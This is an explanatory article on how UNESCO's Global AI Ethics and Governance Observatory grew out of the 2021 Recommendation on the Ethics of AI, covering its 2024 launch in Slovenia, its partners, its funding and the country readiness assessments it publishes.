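# The Founding and 2024 Launch of the UNESCO Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory

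## From the 2021 Recommendation to plans for an observatory, 2021–2023

The Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory is an online platform where UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, publishes national assessments, research and good practices on the ethics and governance of AI. UNESCO presented it in February 2024 at a forum in Slovenia. Its intended users are policymakers, regulators, academics, companies and civil society, according to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), an inventory of UN projects from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

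The Observatory is one of several means of carrying out UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), which the organisation's 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The first draft of the Recommendation, in May 2020, already included the idea of an observatory, whose name and purpose changed several times before anything went online.

### A voluntary standard

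UNESCO's recommendations are weaker than its conventions, which are treaties that bind the states that ratify them. The General Conference, the assembly of all member states, adopts a recommendation, and each government then decides how far to put it into practice. Under the resolution that opens UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their own systems require. Russia proposed that phrase during the negotiations, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Several other states thought this was already understood, but they accepted the addition.

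The Recommendation contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data, gender, health and labour. It is not a binding treaty, and governments that ignore it face no penalty. Its effect therefore depends on whether officials know what to do, whether they have the staff and laws to do it, and whether anyone can see what they have done. Countries also start from very different positions, as the member states acknowledged in paragraph 49. This is why the Recommendation emphasises methods, training and the exchange of information, which might have been secondary to the obligations in a treaty.

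### What UNESCO may do, and what states may consider

The chapter on monitoring and evaluation runs from paragraph 131 to paragraph 134. Under paragraph 131 the main duty falls on governments, which should monitor and evaluate their own AI ethics policies "credibly and transparently". UNESCO's part is to support them, and the paragraph lists five ways in which it "can contribute":

- (a) a method for Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), with guidance and training materials for officials;
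- (b) a readiness assessment methodology, with which states can find out how prepared they are;
- (c) a method for judging, before and after the fact, whether AI ethics policies work;
- (d) stronger analysis of those policies, and reporting on them, based on evidence;
- (e) collecting and disseminating progress, innovations, research, data and statistics, "including through existing initiatives", so that states can share good practices and learn from each other.

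Item (e) comes close to describing the later Observatory's work, but it doesn't specify how that work should be done. UNESCO could have carried it out by publishing a yearly report or by contributing material to a database that another organisation already ran.

The word "observatory" appears three paragraphs later, in paragraph 134, which states that "Member States may wish to consider possible mechanisms for monitoring and evaluation" and gives an "AI ethics observatory" as one example. The others include an ethics commission, a repository on ethical AI development, a way of sharing experience, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) and an assessment guide for anyone who builds or uses AI. The paragraph is addressed to governments, and a ministry could reasonably read it as suggesting a national observatory, support for an international one, or neither.

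One paragraph gave UNESCO the function and another gave states the idea of the body, but neither amounts to an instruction to build the Observatory. The wording on readiness is firmer. Under paragraph 49, "UNESCO will" develop a methodology for interested states, while the monitoring chapter has no such sentence about an observatory. It is fair to say that the Recommendation allowed and perhaps encouraged the Observatory, but did not require it. Paragraph 137 adds some support by making UNESCO the principal UN agency for promoting the Recommendation, and it also obliges UNESCO to avoid duplicating the work of other UN bodies.

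### How the observatory entered the text

UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020 to write a draft. Their first version, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May, already proposed an "AI observatory covering ethical compliance across UNESCO's areas of competence". It also proposed a procedure for states to comment on each other's initiatives and a "compliance meter" for developers. All three were ways of checking conduct. This version made member states responsible for collecting and spreading good practice, with UNESCO in support.

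A public consultation over the summer produced more than 50,000 comments, and the experts rewrote the chapter. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, renamed the "AI observatory" an "AI ethics observatory" and changed the compliance meter into an assessment guide. Collecting and disseminating information moved to a new list of what UNESCO could contribute, which later became paragraph 131. The list also included "the publication of a comparative index" of AI ethics policies. In the preamble, the experts cited the AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so they knew of an existing platform with a similar name and a related purpose.

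Forty-eight member states then sent written comments, and representatives of 102 negotiated online in April and June 2021. Between the two sessions, experts from 70 countries spent twelve days working through more than 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134. The text approved in June, which UNESCO (2021) issued, dropped the comparative index and added the phrase "including through existing initiatives". The experts' earlier draft had said that possible mechanisms "may include" an observatory, but the governments changed this to say that states "may wish to consider" one. The General Conference adopted these paragraphs in November without substantive changes.

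The word "observatory" stayed in the text through every round, but the proposal became weaker. In May 2020, the observatory was to cover compliance. By June 2021, it was one of several optional mechanisms, and the firmest language concerned information sharing.

Russia objected even to this. Its delegation argued that the monitoring chapter put too much weight on evaluation, which was not UNESCO's business, and that such a long chapter was premature for a new subject. It also wanted both assessment methods to be available only "upon request". Many other states disagreed, pointing out that UNESCO already did similar work and that the words "interested Member States" in paragraph 49 gave enough protection. UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences told the meeting that practical tools and guidance fell within the organisation's mandate. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda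 Geingos of Namibia, did not record why the comparative index was dropped. A plausible reason is that states did not want to be ranked, and UNESCO has been careful about ranking since.

### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

The Observatory's main source of material to publish was to be the method in item (b), the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM). This is a long questionnaire with a procedure for answering it. UNESCO's secretariat wrote a first draft, and a High-Level Expert Group of more than 20 specialists revised it in five sub-groups, one for each dimension of readiness.

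UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) opens with five general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and what stands in the way of regulation. The rest falls under the five dimensions, which are divided into categories and then into indicators. Some indicators are quantitative, while others are qualitative and call for a written answer with links to laws or policies.

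| Dimension | A qualitative question | A quantitative indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Does the country have a national AI strategy? | Score on the Open Data Inventory |
| Social and cultural | Is there online material for training AI systems in indigenous languages? | Gender gap in internet use |
| Scientific and educational | Are there AI ethics courses for the general public? | AI publications per capita |
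| Economic | Is there a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market? | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills |
| Technological and infrastructural | Does the country take part in setting AI standards? | Distance to the closest data centre |

The qualitative questions cover more than whether a law exists. A country with a national AI strategy answers ten more questions about it, including whether anyone has assessed its efficacy, whether it has a budget and whether outside groups had a say in it. Many of the figures come from public datasets, and UNESCO can fill them in beforehand for the country to correct. Several of these figures, such as the share of people with electricity, measure general development more than anything specific to AI. UNESCO accepts that a team may not be able to answer every question, but the team should cover every category.

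An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment, with the support of a national team. That team ideally brings together a specialist from a UNESCO field office, the country's national commission for UNESCO, several ministries, academics, civil society and business. In an annex for its field offices, UNESCO sketched the sequence, as an example that each country can adapt:

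1. UNESCO and its field offices choose the countries, or governments apply.
2. UNESCO secures political support at a high level, so that ministries open their doors, and sets up the national team.
3. A local consultant coordinates the work, with help from UNESCO's headquarters and, where necessary, an international expert.
4. A national launch event follows, with training and agreement on a plan of action.
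5. Halfway through, a workshop looks at missing data and how to obtain it.
6. At a concluding workshop the team presents a draft report to a wider group for comment, and introduces the EIA.
7. UNESCO and its partners circulate the final report in the country and publish it on the Observatory.

The report describes where the country stands on each dimension. In consultation with the government, UNESCO also draws up a roadmap for the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. Governments can ask for a new assessment later and measure their progress against the roadmap.

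Officials who took part in an assessment are more likely to act on it, but they also sit on the team that supplies the answers, so a RAM report falls between an outside audit and a self-description. UNESCO wrote that the aim was "not to rank countries against each other", but it left room for comparison on particular topics. For policy questions, it sent the teams to the OECD's observatory, which by then held over 800 policy initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. A second platform therefore needed its own material, and the country reports were the most likely source.

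Whereas the RAM concerns a country, the EIA is a structured procedure for assessing a single AI system. The team behind the system works with the communities it affects to identify the harms the system may cause and the steps that would prevent them.

### Names and promises, 2022–2023

UNESCO began to announce an observatory soon after the Recommendation was adopted. An undated flyer, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "Global Observatory of the Ethics of AI" as a digital platform on policies and "advances on the ground". It must date from after November 2021 and probably from before the end of 2022, since both assessment tools were still "to be developed". The first firmly dated mention is from 25 May 2022, when Mariagrazia Squicciarini, head of the executive office in UNESCO's social and human sciences sector, gave a presentation on the Recommendation.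 A slide on help for member states in *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Squicciarini, 2022) lists an "Observatory of Ethical AI" alongside a global forum, a women's network, a pool of experts and "analytical works". The slide doesn't describe the observatory or give an opening date.

Within about six months of the adoption, the observatory that paragraph 134 had left to states as a possibility had become a UNESCO project and lost most of its connection with monitoring. In a brochure of key facts about the Recommendation, UNESCO (2023) called the "Global Observatory on the Ethics of AI" a "one-stop-shop" for the latest analysis on ethical AI around the world and for what countries learned in carrying out the Recommendation. Gabriela Ramos, the assistant director-general, wrote in the foreword that "work is being done to launch" it.

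In July 2023, UNESCO gave more specific plans, announcing that it had published the RAM and that country reports would appear on its "AI Ethical Observatory". It promised to unveil the site "in the coming weeks" with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as its launch partner. The platform would be an "online transparency portal" for data and analysis, and a place to share good practices. IT Edge News (2023) carried the announcement almost as a press release and gave no date beyond "this month". Media India's *UNESCO to support over 50 nations in designing Ethical AI Policy* (2023) reported the same statement on 19 July 2023 and placed the RAM's publication earlier that month, so the announcement dates from between 1 and 19 July.

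UNESCO also said that 50 countries were engaged in the RAM that year, and named 27 of them. These countries had not necessarily finished their reports, which the platform would depend on. The European Commission, Japan's development cooperation, the Patrick McGovern Foundation and the Latin American development bank CAF funded the RAM.

How and when the Turing Institute joined is harder to establish. On 22 May 2023, the British technology minister Paul Scully told the House of Commons that UK organisations such as the Institute had "supported the development of implementation tools" for the Recommendation (Scully, 2023, *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework*). He did not say which tools or mention an observatory. A likely link is David Leslie, the Institute's director of ethics and responsible innovation research, who also serves on UNESCO's High-Level Expert Group, according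 to the AI Standards Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute*. That group revised the RAM. The Institute had thus contributed to UNESCO's tools by May 2023 at the latest, and UNESCO named it as a partner in the Observatory two months later. The date of any agreement between them remains unknown.

The "coming weeks" became about seven months, until the forum in Slovenia. In the Observatory's entry in the UN inventory, ITU gives yet another date, December 2023, as the start of the project, classes it as "research/database" and leaves the end date open. Planning must have begun earlier, because UNESCO had mentioned the idea publicly since at least May 2022. December 2023 may be when UNESCO formally opened the project or first put pages online, but the entry contains no explanation.

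UNESCO's other start dates are also inconsistent. It launched the RAM in Prague on 13 December 2022, at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, and published it in July 2023. In the July announcement, UNESCO dated the launch of its network of advisers, AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, to June 2023, but the inventory dates it to February 2024. December 2023 is best treated as an administrative date. Even the 2024 inventory uses the future tense for the Observatory's main content: the Observatory "will host" the results from the countries taking part in the RAM.

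## The launch in Slovenia, February 2024

UNESCO presented the Observatory at the second Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, held on 5 and 6 February 2024 at the Brdo Congress Centre near Kranj, Slovenia. Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation organised the event under UNESCO's patronage. More than 600 people from almost 70 countries took part, according to *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on the Slovenian government's website, GOV.SI.

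The forum's theme was "Changing the Landscape of AI Governance". Media Rights Agenda's *Slovenia Hosts 2nd Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes the plan for the two days. On the first day, decision-makers would compare global, regional and national approaches. On the second, specialists would discuss narrower subjects, such as AI supervision and AI's effects on gender equality. The plan also included the launch of a "Global AI Ethics Observatory", one of several UNESCO initiatives.

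### The first day

Monday morning's sessions were on the RAM. Representatives of 15 countries described the state of AI at home in two panels, according to GOV.SI's *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant*. The first panel included Chile, Senegal, Vietnam, Estonia and the United States, and the second included Gabon, Uruguay and Romania. Jamaica reported that its working body on AI had three members under 30, and Romania reported that the prime minister's office had an AI adviser whom companies could also consult.

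GOV.SI reported that around 50 countries, including Slovenia, were already using the RAM and that another 150 would join in the near future. The first figure matches what UNESCO had announced in July 2023, but the second is too high because it would bring the total to about 200, and UNESCO has only 194 members.

The Observatory came next, in what GOV.SI called "a quick discussion" at the start of the afternoon. Three people presented it:

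- Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO;
- David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute;
- Reinhard Scholl of ITU, the programme chair of AI for Good, ITU's series of events on uses of AI.

The forum then officially opened with speeches by Slovenia's deputy prime minister, UNESCO's director-general Audrey Azoulay, and Marija Pejčinović Burić, secretary general of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. Pejčinović Burić (2024), in *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, spoke mostly about the Council's planned convention on AI, a binding treaty due to open for signature that spring. She did not mention the Observatory.

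The order made sense, because governments described their assessments before UNESCO showed where it would publish them. But the Observatory took up only a small part of the two days, and other participants paid it little attention afterwards. The Slovenian government left it out of its short summary of the forum. UNESCO's *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an October account of the part played by the president of its General Conference, also omits the Observatory and gives stronger national regulation and international collaboration as the main results.

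### What the Observatory was for

The observatory's aims have to be pieced together from what the partners and the host government published at the time, because the public records of the launch include no founding document that lists them. Those publications do not all give the same aims.

- Publishing readiness assessments. GOV.SI reported that the Observatory would collect countries' assessments and reports on the method. Leslie's university described the same function as a platform where nations share detailed information about their readiness, in Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory*.
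- Collecting good practices. Both GOV.SI and Queen Mary University of London include this, together with analysis of AI governance.
- Connecting networks, platforms and partnerships. Only GOV.SI gives this purpose, without naming the networks.
- Supporting research. According to GOV.SI, the Observatory would assist with studies of new technologies, their ethical uses and their implications. An article of 13 February, lifelong-learning.lu's *UNESCO launches Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory* (2024), connects this work with the AI Ethics and Governance Lab, a part of the platform for outside experts.
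- Widening who takes part. This comes from Leslie, whom Queen Mary University of London quoted as hoping to amplify "the voices of those who have not yet sufficiently been included" in international discussions.

In its 2024 inventory of UN projects, ITU added the aim of helping countries learn from one another's experience. Ramos said in a statement carried by lifelong-learning.lu that governments had stopped asking whether to regulate AI and now asked how, and that the Observatory would start to provide "some of the answers".

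None of these accounts includes monitoring. The compliance role in the 2020 draft was gone, and nobody promised that the Observatory would check what governments did. Publishing an assessment would expose a government's weaknesses to outsiders, which might put some pressure on it as a side effect if anyone read the reports.

Widening participation is the hardest of the five purposes to test, because Leslie did not say whose voices were missing or how a website would bring them in. A published assessment or a collection of good practices is easy to recognise. The assessments might help to widen participation, because civil society groups help to carry them out. *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge* (2024), from Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation, reports that speakers at the forum's last panel described this work and said that the groups supplied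 evidence and recommendations.

Queen Mary University of London also called the platform "first-of-its-kind", which is fair only in a narrow sense. The OECD's observatory already held hundreds of national AI policies, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had launched its own AI readiness assessment in Rwanda, Colombia and Sri Lanka in 2023, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). UNESCO could add a public collection of assessments that followed one method and referred to one agreed standard.

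### Who built it

UNESCO was the lead organisation in every account. The other partners were the Turing Institute and ITU. Sources differ on the role of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that funds AI and data projects with a public purpose. In *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide*, a company blog post published nine months after the launch, Werner (2024) counts it as a full partner.

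| Source | Who built the Observatory | The McGovern Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.SI | UNESCO, "in cooperation with" the Turing Institute and ITU | No mention |
| Queen Mary University of London | UNESCO, ITU and the Turing Institute together | Gave support |
| lifelong-learning.lu | A collaboration of UNESCO, the Turing Institute and ITU | No mention |
| ITU, 2024 inventory | UNESCO, with the Turing Institute as one of 11 academic partners | No mention |
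| Werner | A collaboration of all four | A partner |

The difference between the first two rows matters most because it affects who was responsible for the platform. The three organisations might share responsibility if they developed it together, but the responsibility was UNESCO's if it was setting up the platform with help from the other two. Queen Mary had a reason to emphasise the Turing Institute's part, since Leslie is a professor at Queen Mary with a joint appointment at the Institute. The Slovenian government had no such reason, though its writers were summarising a short presentation.

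The 2024 inventory supports the second reading. Its entry for the Observatory lists UNESCO's Sector for Social and Human Sciences as the responsible department and gives a web address on UNESCO's site. The list of partners is less useful. It gives the UN partners only as "UN", without naming ITU, which publishes the inventory. The 11 academic partners, including Harvard, MIT and the University of Ghana, are the same as those in the entry for AI Ethics Experts Without Borders. Whoever filled in the forms probably used one list for both projects, so it is not reliable evidence of who worked on the Observatory.

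No account describes what each partner did. Leslie's contribution is the easiest to guess, because he belonged to the expert group that revised the RAM and was helping to design an impact assessment to accompany the Council of Europe's treaty. The launch records contain nothing about ITU except its name and Scholl's appearance on stage.

### How finished it was

On the day of the presentation, the Slovenian government wrote that the Observatory "is being set up" and described all its work in the future tense. Queen Mary University of London wrote that Leslie had "co-launched" it, but also used the future tense for its contents. Eight days after the presentation, lifelong-learning.lu described country profiles and global statistics in the present tense, as available to visitors.

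UNESCO most likely opened a working website in February 2024 and expected to add most of the material later, which would make these accounts compatible. Queen Mary directed its readers to a dedicated web page, so something was online, and the article of 13 February is too detailed to have been based only on the speeches. It is unknown how many assessments a visitor could read in full that week. "Launch" is a reasonable word for what happened in Slovenia, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the collection was finished.

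It is also unclear who governed the platform. None of the launch accounts mentions a board, an editor, a written agreement between the partners or rules for deciding what to publish. Formal governance matters more for a platform that publishes assessments of governments than for a small website, because a ministry may ask for changes to a finding it dislikes, and readers cannot tell who would decide whether to make them.

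### Who paid

Nobody published a budget for the Observatory. The best evidence about its funding is a $1.5 million grant to UNESCO that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced less than seven weeks before the forum. The foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) gives the grant's purpose as "to promote ethical governance of AI", with no mention of an observatory. In the same round, the foundation gave the OECD $1 million for an AI index.

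A second grant of $1.5 million followed in December 2024. According to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), it was for civil society networks, policy frameworks and "knowledge resources". The last of these could well include the Observatory. In the same announcement, Ramos thanked the foundation for "intellectual and financial support", though she was speaking of the Recommendation as a whole. The two grants show that the foundation regularly funded UNESCO's work on AI ethics, but not how much of the $3 million, if any, went into the platform.

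At the forum, the foundation's president, Vilas Dhar, chaired the first of Monday's panels on the RAM. GOV.SI described him only as a member of the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI.

The European Commission may also have been a source of funding. In June 2023 it agreed to give UNESCO €4 million to help the least developed countries write their AI laws. In its announcement, which GCED Clearinghouse (2023) reproduced, UNESCO listed the expert network, an annual Global Forum and a toolkit for courts among the things the money would make possible. It didn't list the Observatory, but the list may be incomplete.

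### The first four countries

The "inaugural group" of countries to share information about their readiness included Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco, according to Queen Mary University of London. These four were a small share of the roughly 50 countries using the RAM. Chile and Senegal also spoke on Monday morning, but the Slovenian government did not list Brazil or Morocco on the panels.

These four were also the countries in an earlier UNESCO project called "McGovern I", which ran from 2022 to 2024 with the foundation as a partner. According to ITU, the project aimed to help them turn the Recommendation into national institutions and rules. Each country was to end up with a national AI strategy "developed from a bottom-up approach", and UNESCO would use lessons from the four pilots to plan its work elsewhere.

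The countries probably came first because they had started early and had outside support, so their place in the group is only weak evidence that governments in general were eager to publish. The project also suggests that the "support" Queen Mary mentioned may have been for work in the four countries. The foundation may have paid for that work and contributed little or nothing to the Observatory website, where the results were published.

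### The company pledge

The forum's most widely reported result was a pledge by eight companies and industry bodies to "integrate the values and principles" of the Recommendation when they design and use AI systems. UN News' *World News in Brief* lists the eight as Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefonica, INNIT and GSMA, an association of mobile phone operators.

UNESCO's press release *AI Ethics* gives the terms in more detail. Under the agreement, the companies should look for harmful effects of their systems and act in time to prevent, reduce or remedy them, in line with national law. They should test systems before release. The agreement also calls for ways to assess and reduce risks after release, since many systems are already on the market.

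UNESCO wrote that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their part in guaranteeing human rights. That word is too strong, because in the same press release UNESCO also called the agreement a letter of commitment and mentioned no inspector or penalty. Microsoft and Telefonica also chaired UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI, which was helping to design and carry out the EIA, the procedure for assessing individual AI systems. The companies therefore brought practical knowledge to a tool that might later be used on their own products. UNESCO did not mention the Observatory in the press release, or say that the companies would publish their assessments there.

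The day of the signing is uncertain. The Slovenian news agency STA's *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024) gives Tuesday 6 February, but Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) gives Monday. A UN News bulletin reported the agreement and referred to 6 February as still to come, which suggests that at least the announcement was made on Monday.

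### AI Ethics Experts Without Borders

UNESCO also used the forum to launch AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network of consultants, academics, officials and people from companies that advises governments on the Recommendation. Its members work mainly with the RAM and the EIA, according to ITU, and contribute to UNESCO's own research. Leslie was to have a leading role in the network as well.

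UNESCO had earlier dated this launch to June 2023, probably because of its agreement with the European Commission. It announced the agreement on 27 June, and the text in GCED Clearinghouse states that UNESCO "will establish and operationalize" the network, so in June it had the money and a public commitment. The notice before the forum, Queen Mary's account and the 2024 inventory all date the launch itself to February 2024.

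Some form of the network existed before February 2024. UNESCO listed it in a 2023 brochure among the partner networks it was developing, and ITU names it as a partner in the project with Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco. February 2024 is the better date for the public launch, but some of the experts may have been working in those four countries earlier.

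## What the Observatory contains and how it changed, 2024–2026

The earliest detailed account of the website, published by lifelong-learning.lu on 13 February 2024, a week after the forum, described two main parts besides the RAM. The AI Ethics and Governance Lab was for research, case studies and policy recommendations from outside experts. The "Global Hub" held country profiles on AI and worldwide figures on reported AI incidents, national AI strategies, patent applications and private investment in AI.

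The website of MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, has the same text. The lifelong-learning.lu page credits it to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU site, so the two pages are one account. The text doesn't include the source of the figures or how often UNESCO would update them. Only the count of national strategies has much to do with governance. Investment and patents measure the size of an industry, and the count of reported incidents depends on how closely journalists and researchers look for them.

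UNESCO could fill a country profile with public data even if the country had never used the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), so the number of profiles would not show how many governments had gone through the assessment.

By October 2025 the Lab covered ethics, governance, responsible innovation, standards, institutional capacities, generative AI and neurotechnologies (devices that record or influence the nervous system), according to Boyes (2025) in *AI resources update*, a column for knowledge managers. Boyes also mentions the readiness information but not the statistics. The column is only a few lines long, so the Observatory may still have included the statistics. Its sentence on the Observatory's aim is almost identical to the UN inventory's, which suggests that Boyes was repeating UNESCO's description and had not examined the contents.

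### Chile's assessment

Chile was the first country to complete the RAM, and its report shows what the Observatory was meant to publish. A private firm, Foresight Consultancy, ran the assessment, supported the steering committee and drafted the text, according to the acknowledgements in UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*. UNESCO also thanked Chile's science ministry for its "indispensable" cooperation.

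The report has three sections. The first is a diagnosis of the country's readiness. The second summarises the concerns and priorities that people raised in a national consultation in 2023, and the third contains a roadmap with recommendations on institutions, laws and policies, and skills. UNESCO published some of the findings in a summary:

| Measure | Chile's result |
|---|---|
| Public spending on research and development | 0.34% of GDP in 2020 |
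| Cybersecurity | 5th in the region |
| Government services online | 36th of 193 countries |
| Public engagement with technology | 43rd of 193 countries |
| Trust in government websites and apps | 40th of 100 countries |
| Open data | 52.9 in the Global Data Barometer 2022 |

UNESCO counted the first two results as weaknesses and the rest as relative strengths. Four of the six are rankings, although UNESCO had said that the RAM was not meant to rank countries. These rankings come from existing comparisons, and UNESCO did not combine them into its own score. None of the six results is specific to AI, so the report addresses AI ethics directly only in the answers about laws and institutions and in the consultation.

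When the minister Aisén Etcheverry presented Chile's updated national AI policy in 2024, she said that the update had incorporated the RAM's findings, which were "key to identifying governance gaps", as UNESCO reported. At the time Chile also had a draft AI law, which sorted systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to none evident. UNESCO described the law's principles as aligned with the Recommendation but did not claim that the assessment had produced them.

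The Observatory probably carries the report, but this is harder to confirm. At the launch in February 2024, Queen Mary University of London named Chile among the first countries sharing information there, but did not describe a finished page. Readers can find the report in GCED Clearinghouse, an online library of educational material, and the minister could have used the findings without any website.

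### How many countries took part

According to Werner, more than 55 countries were taking part in the RAM by November 2024, up only slightly from the 50 UNESCO had reported in July 2023.

UNESCO's figure of 60 member states for 2024 counts those it had helped to bring the Recommendation's principles into national laws and policies. That help could take forms other than an assessment, so the two figures can't be compared to show change over time.

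There is no reliable total for 2025 or 2026, but the work continued. Bangladesh presented its report on 20 November 2025. Laos planned to launch its own at a workshop in Vientiane on 27 January 2026, according to UNESCO (2026), and India followed in February at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reported in May that Kazakhstan was starting its assessment. Ukraine has also begun, with a consultancy as UNESCO's partner, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*.

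The number of countries that have finished and published a report would be more useful. Werner wrote in November 2024 that a "comprehensive set of findings" would come out soon, but there is no record of UNESCO releasing one. There is also no public count of the reports on the Observatory, so nobody outside UNESCO can easily check whether it has kept the promise in the ITU inventory to host every participating country's results.

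### Two additions that may not have been finished

Werner also reported that two tools were in development. One was an open directory of civil society organisations that work on AI ethics, governance and human rights. The other was the Responsible and Ethical AI Platform, where members of UNESCO's expert networks would exchange practices and discuss standards. The networks were AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, the Business Council for Ethics of AI and Women4Ethical AI, which works for gender equality in the field.

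Werner wrote on the blog of a company that sells AI audits. UNESCO's own page of key information is a better source on the directory. UNESCO was building the directory with Achim Rosemann of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. A British research grant awarded in 2022 paid for part of the work, and UNESCO paid for the rest.

According to the page, an organisation had to be non-governmental, independent of the state and the market, and active on AI or related technologies to be listed in the directory. UNESCO would exclude groups that promoted extremist views, and it wanted a balance between regions and languages. Each entry would contain a short description, a website, a contact address and, optionally, a summary of projects. An organisation could withdraw its entry at any time. Governments could use the directory to find groups to consult,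 and citizens could use it to find someone nearby to contact with a concern.

The page calls the Observatory "forthcoming", so UNESCO wrote this before the launch. The directory had been in preparation since before February 2024, perhaps since 2022, and in November 2024 Werner still described it as something the Observatory "is building". No later record shows that it opened. *Launch of the GAIEC Civil Society Repository* announced a similar directory, but that one belongs to IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich that runs it with an academic consortium, and not to UNESCO.

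There is even less evidence of the platform for expert networks. Werner's post is the only account of it and gives no opening date, and nothing published since shows that anyone has used it. UNESCO may have finished either tool without announcing it, or dropped both.

### The changing list of partners

ITU's 2024 inventory listed more collaborators for the Observatory than the launch accounts had. Besides the 11 academic institutions, it included more than 70 member states in the Group of Friends of the Recommendation, an open alliance of countries that promote it. The inventory listed the Turing Institute but not ITU itself or the McGovern Foundation.

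The entry does not show that ITU or the private foundation had left. Its three headings for partners are the UN, governments and academia. "UN" could include ITU, and a private foundation fits under none of the headings. The 70 governments support the Recommendation as a whole, and it is unlikely that all of them helped run the website.

Later evidence also suggests that the foundation, at least, did not leave. Werner still named all four founding partners in November 2024. The foundation supported India's assessment in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. This shows that it was still working with UNESCO on the RAM, but not that it was funding the Observatory.

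The Turing Institute's present role is unclear. In October 2025, Boyes recommended the Observatory and the Institute's training programme for public sector AI teams as separate resources, without mentioning that the Institute had helped to found the Observatory. There is no record of the Institute or ITU leaving, or of what either has done for the platform since 2024.

Khaled El-Enany replaced Audrey Azoulay as UNESCO's director-general in November 2025, and the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave the organisation at the end of 2026. A smaller budget could easily affect a website that needs constant updating, but no public document connects either event with the Observatory's staff, money or plans.

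### The 2025 network and the Riyadh forum

On 26 June 2025, at the third Global Forum, in Thailand, UNESCO and its partners launched the Global CSO (civil society organisation) and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy. According to Globethics (2025), a founding member, the network would share research, bring in regional perspectives and help its members influence international standards.

This is close to what David Leslie had hoped the Observatory would do for people left out of international discussions. Globethics had surveyed regional networks of civil society groups and universities, and its preliminary results showed that the main barriers to taking part were a lack of technical expertise, little awareness of opportunities and too little money. A directory could help with awareness by making groups easier to find, but it would not pay for staff or travel.

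Globethics did not mention the Observatory or the planned directory. The network may have taken over some of the directory's purpose, or UNESCO may have intended the two to work together, but no documents support either possibility.

The fourth Global Forum took place in Riyadh in September 2026, hosted by UNESCO and Saudi Arabia. At the opening, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI and that the forum would look at how to put ethical principles into practice (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026). The Observatory had the same purpose, but Xinhua's report did not mention the Observatory. Neither did DevelopmentAid's notice before the event, *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which described the forum as a place to exchange experience of policies and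 regulation. An opening report and a short notice would not necessarily mention a website, so this is weak evidence, but there is no record of UNESCO announcing anything new for the Observatory in Riyadh.

### Objections to the collection

Participation is voluntary, so a government that expects an embarrassing result can decline. UNESCO presents the assessments as help that governments ask for. In the foreword to the Chilean report, it thanked the government for "inviting" it to assist, and in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, it wrote that member states themselves had identified challenges through the RAM. This is a fair defence of the RAM as advice, since a government is more likely to follow a roadmap that it requested. But voluntary participation limits what the Observatory can show about the world, because readers cannot assume that the missing countries resemble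 the ones that took part.

Governments also help carry out their own assessments. In El Salvador, UNESCO worked with the national AI agency, and the assessment placed the country among the region's leaders on readiness, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. The Oman Observer reported that Oman's assessment was prepared "under the supervision of" the ministry responsible for information technology. UNESCO's guidance calls for an independent consultant or research organisation, so either Oman did not follow it or the newspaper did not mention the consultant.

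UNESCO addresses this by bringing in outside researchers and consulting people beyond the ministries. In India, a law firm, UNESCO and the government's IndiaAI Mission worked on the report together and consulted more than 600 people from government, academia, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. Wide consultation makes it harder to hide a problem that many people know about, but it does not determine who approves the final wording.

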